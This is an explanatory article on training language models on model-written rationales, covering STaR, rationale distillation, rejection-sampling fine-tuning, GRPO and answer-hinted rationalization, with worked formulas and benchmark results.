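# Training language models on model-written rationales

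## What is a rationale, and why train a model on one?

Training on model-written rationales is a way to improve a language model using explanations written by a model instead of a person. These may come from the same model or a stronger one. The practice emerged in the early 2020s, and developers now routinely use it to build models that reason in writing before they answer.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given any sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

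Supervised fine-tuning is further training for a model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Each example pairs a prompt x with a target y, the text that the model should write in reply. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which here is the negative log-probability of the target:

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the target, and the sum runs over all the target's tokens. A target token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that fine-tuning uses the same loss as the original training but leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to write replies rather than predict questions. The formula doesn't measure truth, so a model lowers its loss equally by reproducing a true or a false sentence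 in the target.

Researchers call the model that wrote the training targets the teacher and the model being trained the student. The two can be the same model. When the teacher is the stronger model, the process is usually called distillation. Lambert traces its text-based form to work by Kim and Rush in 2016. They wanted a student to match a teacher's probabilities over all possible outputs, but there were too many outputs to sum over, so they trained the student on a single high-probability output from the teacher for each input. This is ordinary fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote.

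### The carpet problem

A rationale is text that gives the steps or reasons connecting a question to an answer. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this example. Jesse's room is 11 feet long and 15 feet wide, and she already has 16 square feet of carpet. How much more does she need to cover the floor? A training set can include this question in two forms, with the same prompt but different targets.

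| Kind of target | Text that the student learns to write |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | 149 |
| Rationale and answer | The area of a room is length × width, so the floor measures 11 × 15 = 165 square feet. Jesse has 16 already. 165 − 16 = 149. |

(In the original the answer stays an expression, (11 × 15) − 16.)

When the target is only the answer, the loss covers a token or two, and many procedures would produce 149 from the numbers in the question. The student needs many such examples to rule out the wrong procedures. The longer target states the rule for areas and shows the order of the operations, and it includes an intermediate result that the student can get right or wrong. According to Hsieh and colleagues, rationales help because they often contain knowledge about the task that is hard to infer from the inputs alone.

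Rationales also help at the time of use. A student that has learned to write 165 before it subtracts can use that number to work out the answer, instead of doing both operations at once. This requires the rationale to come before the answer, and *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a survey by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), reports that most methods use this order. Some put the rationale after the answer, which gives faster replies and keeps a mistake in the rationale from affecting the answer.

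The difference in accuracy can be very large. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) measured it directly on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Three small students, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached 4.2%, 5.2% and 6.1% after training on final answers only, and 30.1%, 57.7% and 74.9% when the targets included the teacher's reasoning. Extra text alone does not explain the gap, because the students reached only 5.9%, 8.6% and 13.6% when trained on reasoning that had been deliberately rewritten to be of little use to them. On MATH, a harder benchmark, training on the teacher's reasoning raised the Qwen student's score from 10.4% to 44.2%, but the smaller Llama's only from 6.5% to 8.2%. The comparison mixes the two benefits, since the students that trained on reasoning also wrote reasoning during the test.

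Learning theory isolates the benefit that comes from information in the training data. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) consider an unknown rule that writes T symbols one after another, the last of which is its answer. One learner sees only the final symbol of each training example, while another sees all T. Both must predict the final symbol for new inputs. If the family of candidate rules is not too rich (technically, if it has finite VC dimension), the number of examples that the learner shown all T symbols needs does not depend on T. For the answer-only learner, the number can grow at practically any rate between constant and proportional to T, depending on the family.

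*CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures how much a single worked example helps a learner rule out wrong rules. If a wrong rule's answers differ from the true rule's on slightly more than a fraction ε of inputs, a random example with only an answer rules it out with probability of about ε, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ε examples. An example that also shows the steps rules it out if either the answer or the steps differ. The measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that a wrong rule matches the true one on both, computed for the wrong rule that is hardest to tell apart from the true one. This measure replaces ε in the bound on the number of examples. If ε is 0.01 and every wrong rule gets at least one step wrong on at least half of all inputs, the measure is at least 0.69, and the bound falls by a factor of about 70.

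These rates apply when the steps in the data are the ones the true rule uses to get its answer. Model-written rationales may not meet this condition. *TraceForge* (2026) notes that written reasoning need not reveal the computation that produced an answer.

### The rationale as a hidden variable

Most datasets record questions and answers and no rationales. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, a method for learning from one's own rationales, therefore treat the rationale as a hidden variable, something that affects the answer but is missing from the data:

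p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and r is one possible rationale. The term p(r | x) is the probability that the model writes that rationale given the question, and p(y | x, r) is the probability that it then gives the answer y, given both the question and the rationale. Σᵣ sums the product of these two probabilities over every rationale the model could write, so p(y | x) is the model's total probability of giving the answer y.

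Suppose a model could write only three rationales for the carpet problem, where the right answer is 149. With probability 0.5, it finds the room's area and subtracts the carpet Jesse already has, then gets the right answer 90% of the time. With probability 0.3, it computes the perimeter instead of the area and never gets the right answer. With probability 0.2, it finds the area but doesn't subtract Jesse's carpet, and still gets the right answer 5% of the time. Its total chance of answering correctly is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.46.

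Real models have far more than three options. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of twenty tokens, which is too many to sum over. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with a lower bound estimated from samples. The paper also distinguishes this p(y | x) from the probability that the model gives y immediately, without a rationale. A model may do well on one and badly on the other.

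The formula also shows which rationales to train on. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) shows that p(y | x) rises fastest when training raises each rationale's probability with a weight of p(r | x, y), the rationale's probability given both the question and the correct answer. In the carpet example, the sound rationale gets 0.45/0.46 of the weight, or about 98%, and the forgetful one gets the other 2%. That 2% is small, but the weakness behind it is general, because a rationale gains weight by leading to the right answer and the formula has no term for whether its steps are sound.

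### From human explanations to model-written ones

People wrote rationales before models could write usable ones. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built *e-SNLI* from SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 6,325 crowdworkers saw pairs with their correct labels, highlighted the words that decided each label, and wrote an explanation. Many used formulas that only repeated the two sentences, and the team had to collect 11% of the explanations again. The team graded a sample of 1,000 by hand and found an error rate of 9.62%, and about twice that for pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first.

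Training a model to explain its labels as well as predict them did not improve its accuracy. It scored 83.96%, compared with 84.01% for the same model trained without explanations. In a hand-checked sample of 100 test pairs, only about a third of its correct labels came with a correct explanation.

Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) had more success in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. They collected explanations for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, again from workers who saw the correct answer. Adding these to a classifier's training data raised its accuracy from 63.8% to 65.5%. The team then fine-tuned a language model on the human explanations, had it write new ones without showing it the answer, and gave those to the classifier, which reached 72.6%. The classifier had the generated explanations during both training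 and testing but the human ones only during training, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the generated explanations were better.

Cost was the main reason to move from human-written rationales to model-written ones. Zelikman and colleagues call it infeasible to have people write a rationale dataset for every interesting kind of problem. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3, a large model of the time, write the explanations instead. They showed it between 8 and 24 explained examples, then a new question with its correct answer, and asked crowdworkers to choose between its explanation and the one in the existing dataset. The workers preferred GPT-3's explanations to those of Rajani and colleagues by 78.9% to 7.2%, with the rest ties, but preferred e-SNLI's to GPT-3's by 49.6% to 40.7%. The researchers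 had carefully written the prompts for these comparisons. When they used explanations written by crowdworkers as the examples instead, the preference for e-SNLI grew to 63.6% against 24.8%.

GPT-3's explanations beat those in a weak human-written dataset but not those in a stronger one. GPT-3 was still attractive because it could easily generate more. Three judges agreed that its first explanation was acceptable for only 46.3% of the CommonsenseQA questions, but with four more attempts, at least one passed for 79.5%. People could therefore judge explanations instead of writing them. Judging is quicker and easier to check, and Wiegreffe and colleagues later trained a filter on such judgments. Much of the later work also generated many rationales and kept the good ones.

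In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert writes that model-written text has "largely won" over human writing as fine-tuning data, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. But the rationales inherit the biases of the models that write them, according to Chen and colleagues.

### Three practices and two questions

Three practices use model-written rationales. In self-taught reasoning, a model attempts questions with known answers and trains on its own successful attempts. In rationale distillation, a stronger teacher writes the rationales and a smaller student learns from them. Examples include Distilling step-by-step and the small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long reasoning trace before each answer. In instruction tuning, the prompts are requests of all kinds, and the student learns to explain its answers. *TraceForge* gives Orca, which learned from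 the explanations of larger models, as an example.

All three raise the question of what the student learns. Its loss falls as its text becomes more like the teacher's. It could lower its loss by learning how to find the area of a room, or by learning that replies to such questions open with a formula, continue with a multiplication and end in a number. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) points out that fine-tuning objectives rarely require the meaning of a reasoning trace to be correct. Evaluation seldom checks the trace either because, as Altabaa and colleagues observe, training scores the steps and the answer together, while the test scores only the answer.

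The other question is which of the teacher's errors the student learns. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical reasoning, found that distillation improved the answers but made the written reasoning worse. Even when both of the rationales compared reached the correct answer, the distilled one was substantially noisier. Checking only the final answers would miss this difference, and since developers often use one model's rationales to train the next, the missed faults can end up in another student's training data.

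## How does a model learn from its own rationales?

STaR, the method from Zelikman and colleagues, trains a model on its own successful attempts in a loop. In its simplest form, one round has four steps:

1. Place a few worked examples, each with a question, a rationale and an answer, in front of every training question. For CommonsenseQA there were ten.
2. Have the model write a rationale and an answer for each question. It decodes greedily, meaning that it always picks the most probable next token, so each question gets one attempt.
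3. Apply the answer filter, which keeps an attempt only if its final answer matches the one in the dataset.
4. Fine-tune the original model to write the kept rationales and answers.

The fine-tuned model then attempts all the questions again, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. Each round starts training from the original model to avoid overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Progress therefore carries over only through the training data, because a better model solves more questions and the next training set includes them. For example, GPT-J, the model in these experiments, at first got under 1% of two-digit sums right, and it generally stayed poor at sums of a given length until it had become good at sums one digit shorter.

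People write only the handful of examples. The other rationales are answer-blind, meaning that the model wrote them without sight of the correct answer. (The full version of STaR also retries failed questions with the answer in view, which is called rationalization.)

### The filter as a reward

The loop approximates a policy gradient, a standard technique in reinforcement learning (RL), where a system makes attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Take one question x. Let p(r, a | x) be the probability that the model writes the rationale r and then the answer a, and let R(a) be 1 if a is correct and 0 if it is not. The model's expected reward is

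J = Σ p(r, a | x) · R(a)

The sum runs over every possible pair of rationale and answer. Wrong answers add nothing, so J is just the model's total probability of answering correctly, which was 0.46 in the carpet example. Training should move the model's parameters in the direction that raises J fastest, written ∇J. R(a) doesn't depend on the parameters, so

∇J = Σ R(a) · ∇p(r, a | x)

There are far too many pairs to sum over. But the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so ∇p = p · ∇log p, and

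∇J = Σ p(r, a | x) · R(a) · ∇log p(r, a | x)

Each term is now weighted by the probability of its own text, so the sum is an average over what the model writes and can be estimated from a sample of attempts. A wrong attempt contributes nothing because R(a) = 0, while a correct one contributes ∇log p of its text, which is the direction in which supervised fine-tuning on that text would move the model. Discarding the wrong attempts and fine-tuning on the rest is therefore a policy-gradient method with rewards of 0 and 1. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) likewise treats such methods as a special case of REINFORCE, a classic policy-gradient algorithm.

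STaR departs from the formula in two ways. It uses greedy decoding, which replaces random samples with a single high-probability attempt and makes the estimate less noisy but biased. It also takes many training steps on one batch of attempts, although the formula requires attempts from the current model, which changes after the first step. Training on text that the model currently produces is called on-policy, and training on text from any other source, including an earlier version of the model, is called off-policy.

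*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) derives nearly the same loop from expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit models with hidden variables. One step weights the model's samples by their reward, and the next fine-tunes the model on the weighted samples. If both steps are exact, a lower bound on the log-probability of success never decreases from one round to the next. This guarantee covers only the training questions.

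The filter does not change the relative frequency of the rationales that pass it. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) proves that fine-tuning on filtered samples from the original model minimizes the forward KL to that model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up. Forward KL measures how far a model's probabilities are from a target's, weighting each output by its probability under the target. In the carpet example, a student that matched the target perfectly would always answer 149 but would still leave out the subtraction 2% of the time.

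### Results on GPT-J

GPT-J is an open model with 6 billion parameters. The table compares its accuracy under three methods: STaR without the answer hint, ordinary fine-tuning on answers, and few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes worked examples but the model gets no further training.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, answers only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Few-shot, with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
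| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without the hint | 68.8% | 10.1% |

STaR outperformed fine-tuning on answers despite using less data. Its final training set covered 69.7% of the CommonsenseQA training questions and 25.0% of those in GSM8K, because it could use only questions the model had solved. However, its lead on CommonsenseQA shrank to less than a point when Zelikman and colleagues left the worked examples out of the prompts during fine-tuning. Accuracy was then 60.9%. They also reported the best results from each run, which slightly overstates the method's performance.

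Zelikman and colleagues asked people to judge the rationales, because higher accuracy does not show that the rationales improved. They chose 50 CommonsenseQA questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both with few-shot prompting and after STaR training. For ten of these questions each, twenty crowdworkers ranked three rationales by how well they justified the answer: one from the few-shot model, one from the STaR-trained model, and a human one from the dataset of Rajani and colleagues. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR rationale above the few-shot one (p = 0.039), and 74% more likely to prefer it to the human one. The researchers take the preference over human rationales as a sign of how hard it is to get crowdworkers to write good explanations, since some had written only that no other answer made sense. They do not conclude that GPT-J explains as well as people do.

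Even the trained model often gave a correct answer with an argument that didn't support it. When asked what someone might get from learning about science, it wrote that the answer must be something people get from learning about science, that learning about science increases knowledge, and that the answer was therefore "increased knowledge". When asked where a small dog would be barking after a squirrel ran home, it wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was a tree. One rationale in the ranking study, about a museum with narrow halls, started from the premise that the answer must cause sore feet and ended with "crowding", which was correct.

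### How luck passes the filter

The answer filter would keep all three of these rationales, since it checks only the final answer. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, can reason its way through 40 of them, and guesses on the other 60. With five choices per question, 12 of the guesses will be right on average. The filter keeps 52 rationales, and 12 of them (23%) are unsound. With two choices, 30 guesses pass, and 30 of the 70 kept rationales (43%) are unsound. In general, if the model can reason through a share k of the questions and each has c choices, the unsound share of the kept rationales is

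((1 − k) / c) / (k + (1 − k) / c)

The real share of unsound rationales may be higher, because a model can guess better than chance. Simple cues, such as picking the choice closest in meaning to the question, get about 30% on CommonsenseQA. At that rate, 18 of the 60 guesses pass, and 31% of the kept rationales are unsound. The share is also higher for weak models. GPT-J's few-shot accuracy of 36.6% is consistent with reasoning correctly through about 21% of the questions and guessing at random on the rest. In that case, 43% of its first training set would be unsound.

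A model is less likely to get the right answer by luck when it doesn't choose from a fixed list. In the addition experiments, incorrect working almost always led to a wrong sum. Zelikman and colleagues say STaR has trouble with yes-or-no questions and other two-way choices, and they leave open how to filter out bad reasoning in those cases.

Sampling several attempts per question can produce more rationales, but it requires decoding at a higher temperature, which flattens the token probabilities so that less likely tokens come up more often. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, and the resulting models were consistently worse. Extra attempts give a bad rationale more chances to end in the right answer and pass the filter. A model that guesses blindly among five choices has a 20% chance of passing with one attempt and an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten. If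 the model guessed on 60 questions and reasoned soundly on 40, and the filter kept one correct attempt per question, about 54 of the guessed questions would enter the training set alongside the 40 sound ones. The effect was clearest in arithmetic, where the written workings gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving. Guessing among choices cannot explain that case, but perhaps the model could do the shortest sums without its workings, so nonsense passed the filter there too.

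The first round works only if few-shot accuracy is above chance. If k is 0, any rationale that passes the filter does so by luck, and if none pass, there is no training set. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic. The same problem persists in current RL, where a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. In the practitioner's guide *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) advises fine-tuning first and then, if the reward stays at zero, giving credit for partial success.

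Programs can also pass by luck if their tests are weak. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B on sets of 5,000 programs that differed in their results on stricter tests. When the programs had passed the stricter tests, training slightly lowered the share of problems the model solved on the first try but clearly raised the share it solved within ten tries. Training on programs that had failed them hurt performance more.

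### More attempts, and a use for the wrong ones

Later researchers sampled many attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and did see gains. They used stronger starting models and worked mostly on mathematics and code, where lucky answers are rare. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used a version they called rejection sampling fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, then had it write 100 more per question. Their filter also ran the equations in Python and rejected any solution with a miscalculation. This catches an error like 11 × 15 = 155, but not a solution that calculates a perimeter when the question needs an area. On average, 53 of the 100 solutions were correct, but these contained only about five different lists of equations. The researchers kept one solution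 for each list, added these to the human solutions and trained the original model again on the combined set, which raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%.

The number of distinct solutions mattered more than the number of correct ones. Keeping the duplicates made training take much longer and gave similar accuracy. The larger LLaMA-33B wrote 89 correct solutions per question, but fewer than three of them were distinct, and it gained nothing from training on them. When Yuan and colleagues pooled solutions from several models, LLaMA-7B reached 49.3% accuracy.

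Singh and colleagues dropped the human solutions and repeated the loop with Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They kept at most ten correct attempts per question, since easy questions would otherwise fill the training set. On MATH, three rounds brought the largest model to 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so samples from an improved model helped slightly more than extra samples from the original. On APPS, a smaller set of programming problems, accuracy on the training problems kept climbing, but test accuracy fell in the second round, probably from overfitting. When the team trained on one solution to each of about 5,000 MATH questions, the model's own solutions gave better results than human-written ones.

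Singh and colleagues restarted training from the original model in every round, as STaR does. When they continued from the previous round's model instead, accuracy on APPS was about the same, but the model did substantially worse on HumanEval, a coding benchmark it had not trained on. Later methods differ on this choice, and *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists several variants from 2024 and 2025 that continue from the previous round's model.

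All these methods throw away the wrong attempts. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses them to train a second model, a verifier, that predicts whether a solution is correct. It pairs correct and incorrect solutions to the same question and applies direct preference optimization, which trains a model to raise the probability of the better text in each pair relative to the worse one. At test time, the first model writes 64 candidates and the verifier picks one. With LLaMA 2 models, this improved accuracy on mathematics and code by 4 to 17 percentage points over earlier methods.

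Each test question then takes 64 attempts instead of one, but the extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the verifier also beat a majority vote among the same number of answers. When Hosseini and colleagues also used the verifier to choose training data, they saw no substantial gain on the one coding task they tried. The labels may be the reason, since the verifier learned from final answers and test results, which counted a rationale as correct even if it reached the right answer by luck.

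Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, trained Mistral 7B, an open model, on ordinary web text instead of questions and answers, and had it write short rationales after every token. Each rationale's reward was the log-probability that the model gave to the next words in the text after writing it, minus the average over the other rationales at the same point. Accuracy without worked examples rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, though the model had not trained on either task. Writing rationales at every token takes a lot of compute, so *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) reduces them in stages, and in the last stage uses RL to train the model to predict text without them.

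### From filtering to reinforcement learning

The best-known successor is the RL used to train DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first trained R1-Zero without fine-tuning it on rationales beforehand. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the required tags. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The rationales grew into long reasoning traces in which the model checked its work and changed its approach.

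The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at each question and gives each attempt i a weight

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

R1-Zero made 16 attempts per question. If 4 of them are correct and the reward is 1 or 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the wrong attempts less probable, whereas STaR would ignore them. If all 16 get the same reward, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question in that step. GRPO also collects new attempts from the current model throughout training.

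Researchers disagree about how much the wrong attempts contribute. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with a method that trains only on correct attempts but keeps sampling new ones from the current model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 23.6% on three mathematics benchmarks before training. Training on correct attempts alone raised the average to 52.3%, or to 56.1% with a correction for differences between the model that wrote the samples and the one being trained. GRPO raised it to 56.3%. The model trained only on correct attempts improved faster at first, but its outputs soon became less varied and the GRPO-trained model overtook it.

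Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap when the samples were not renewed. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B to filter, transform and count ranges of integers. On one set of 73 training questions, GRPO raised test accuracy from 67.3% to 77.8%, while one round of rejection sampling resulted in 66.9%. Three rounds, each with samples from the latest model, closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. This improvement is tentative because running the same test on a different machine could shift a score by up to 2.3 points.

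The two studies are compatible. Xiong and colleagues constantly refreshed their samples and drew on about 860,000 problems, whereas Chaudhry's single round sampled the model only once, before training, on at most 100 problems. Easy questions also dominated Chaudhry's filtered data. About one-third of the questions in the training set were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 kept attempts answered them. Unlike Singh and colleagues, Chaudhry did not limit the number of attempts kept per question. Fresh samples and a balanced training set therefore seem to account for a good part of GRPO's advantage, though neither study fully separates their effect from that of learning from mistakes.

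Chaudhry's test also shows that GRPO has the same limit as the filter. Training made the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but did not teach it to solve new ones. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems, the untrained model solved 98.0% at least once, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

### What survives in current practice

| Method | Attempts per question | Training starts from | Wrong attempts |
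|---|---|---|---|
| STaR (2022) | 1 per round | original model | discarded |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning (2023) | 100, once | original model | discarded |
| Singh and colleagues (2023) | 32 or 64 per round | original model | discarded |
| V-STaR (2024) | 16 per round | original model | used to train a verifier |
| R1-Zero (2025) | 16 per step | current model | made less probable |

Models now rarely learn from single greedy attempts, and RL has replaced the repeated rounds of filtering and fine-tuning. Developers still filter and fine-tune, but usually before RL or between two stages of it. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so for the final DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek trained a model on more readable examples before running RL. It then sampled from the resulting model, filtered the samples and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning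 problems, before a last stage of RL. According to Lambert, the makers of Qwen 3 and MiMo followed the same procedure.

Reports from 2026 describe similar sequences. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by RL on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about weather data, uses rejection sampling before RL. Its filter is stricter than STaR's because the model must both reach the right answer and call the tool that the question requires. The filter keeps at most two attempts per question, preferring those with fewer errors and fewer turns.

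These extra conditions concern the model's actions and the form of its output, but they do not test whether the argument is sound. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another recent recipe, trains with RL on mathematics, puzzles and science questions. For 83.5% of its prompts, the checker compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. The median length of these reference answers is five tokens.

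## Do rationales written with the answer in view make good training data?

STaR discards wrong attempts, so the model learns nothing from questions it always fails. Zelikman and colleagues found that the model therefore stops improving once a round produces no newly solved questions. The remaining questions are the hard ones, from which the model has the most to learn.

Their remedy is rationalization. After a failed attempt, the model gets the question again with the correct answer marked and writes a rationale for that answer. In one prompt, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the word CORRECT appears next to "grocery cart". If the rationale passes the answer filter, it is added to the training set with the mark removed, as if the model had found the answer without help. Below, "hinted rationale" means a rationale that a model wrote with the correct answer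 in view.

On CommonsenseQA, rationalization raised GPT-J's accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, reached 73.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. Hinted rationales covered only 8.5% of the training questions, but the share that GPT-J solved without a hint also rose, from 69.7% to 78.2%. The accuracy gain was larger, from 60.9% to 69.9%, when Zelikman and colleagues left the worked examples out of the fine-tuning prompts.

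One round of training raised GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%, and the model learned sums of several lengths at once instead of one after another. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, and the higher figure came after ten extra rounds. Hinted rationales covered just 0.5% of the GSM8K questions, which suggests that GPT-J could seldom write reasoning that ended in the right answer even when the prompt contained it.

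### What a visible answer changes

An ordinary attempt is a sample from p(r | x), while rationalization aims to sample from p(r | x, y), which also takes the correct answer into account. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / p(y | x)

A rationale becomes more probable if it leads to the correct answer more often than the model's rationales do on average. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, work out how much this helps. Let s be a rationale's chance of leading to the correct answer, and μ the average of s over the model's ordinary rationales. For rationales drawn from p(r | x, y), the average is

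μ + Var(s) / μ

where Var(s) is the variance of s. This is never less than μ. In the carpet example, the three rationales had chances of 0.9, 0 and 0.05, and the average rises from 0.46 to 0.88.

The formula describes an ideal reweighting of rationales that the model would write anyway. With the answer in its prompt, the model can write rationales that it would almost never write otherwise, such as one that begins "the answer is 149, so we need a subtraction that gives 149". The formula gives this rationale a weight near zero because p(r | x) is near zero, but the model may still write it often when prompted with the answer. The score s doesn't rule it out either, because the text leads to the correct answer nearly every time.

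Rationales written with the answer in view can still contain real reasons for it. Lin and colleagues showed Qwen3-1.7B the answers to 50 questions it had failed in all of eight attempts. For more than half, the model then wrote reasoning that GPT-5 judged coherent and free of any sign that the writer knew the answer. One question was which renewable source comes closest to running at full capacity all the time. Without the answer, the model chose hydroelectric power. When shown the correct answer, geothermal energy, it wrote that hydroelectric output varies with location and season, while a geothermal plant can run continuously.

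*ExPO* (2025), which also deals with problems that a model cannot yet solve, sets two conditions for a useful training example. Given the question without the answer, the example must be text that the current model could plausibly produce, and it must be better than the model's failed attempts. A hint helps an example meet the second condition but may make it fail the first.

Lin and colleagues address this by training the hinted and unhinted modes of one model together. They reward a hinted rationale if it makes the correct answer more probable than unhinted rationales do on average, and they add a KL penalty that pulls the two distributions together. After training on general questions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 35.0% for GRPO. After training on mathematics, it averaged 45.0% over six benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for GRPO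 and 44.3% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Seeing the answer seems to have helped less in mathematics, where removing the KL penalty slightly improved the results.

### Using hints only to get started

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* describes TRICE, a method that replaces hinted rationales with ones written without the answer. It stores one rationale for each training question, and the first may come from a prompt that includes the answer. Each time training returns to the question, the current model writes a new rationale without the answer, which replaces the stored one if it is correct. The model then trains on the stored rationale if that rationale is correct. If the model solves a question once in 20 attempts, a hinted rationale lasts about 20 visits on average. Over time, the stored set comes closer to the distribution that Bayes' rule defines, because new rationales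 enter it only from attempts made without the answer.

TRICE also corrects STaR's bias against hard questions. STaR approximately maximizes the average of p(y | x), the chance of a correct answer. Since ∇p = p · ∇log p, a question the model solves 1% of the time has one-fiftieth the weight of one it solves half the time. TRICE instead maximizes the average of log p(y | x), which removes the factor p.

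The researchers tested TRICE on Google's PaLM 2-M, keeping the model fixed and training only a set of input vectors placed before each question. On 27 varied reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, TRICE scored 72.8% and STaR 62.0%. TRICE ended with correct rationales for 98.8% of the training questions, and STaR for 91.6%. On GSM8K, TRICE scored 74.7% and STaR 53.5%, but rejection sampling without hints did better than both, at 77.9%. These results do not isolate the effect of hints, because STaR also trained for many steps on a single greedy rationale per question and nearly memorized those rationales.

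In a further experiment, the team trained a separate model to write rationales with the answer in view. It learned to reason almost exactly as the answer-blind model did, including its mistakes, and then insert the correct answer at the end. In one run, the KL divergence between the two models, a measure of how much their outputs differ, was about 0.61 nats over the reasoning and 42.5 nats over the final answer. The answer filter would accept such a rationale even when the reasoning pointed to a different answer.

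### A test that changes only the hint

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared hinted and answer-blind rationales for the same mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, wrote two reasoning traces per problem under each of two prompts. The answer-blind prompt contained only the problem, while the hinted prompt also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The team applied the same answer filter to both sets of traces and kept the 935 problems with a correct trace under each prompt. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answer-blind traces and another on the hinted ones, using the same settings.

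The original model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Each score below is the average of three training runs.

| Test | Student of answer-blind traces | Student of hinted traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Minerva (university-level science and mathematics) | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |

The answer-blind traces left the model's MATH-500 accuracy almost unchanged, while the hinted ones lowered it by 16.2 points. With the hinted traces, accuracy did not fall on the easiest of the five MATH levels, but fell by 21.4 points on the fourth.

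Length does not explain the damage. The median hinted trace had about 18,200 characters, compared with 24,700 for the answer-blind ones, so Lee and colleagues shortened each answer-blind trace to the length of its hinted partner, keeping the correct answer. A new student trained on the shortened traces scored 95.0%.

The student trained on hinted traces gave no answer within the 32,768-token limit on 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. On problems that both answered, it was still 9.5 points less accurate. Although it had trained on shorter traces, its traces during the test were 29% longer.

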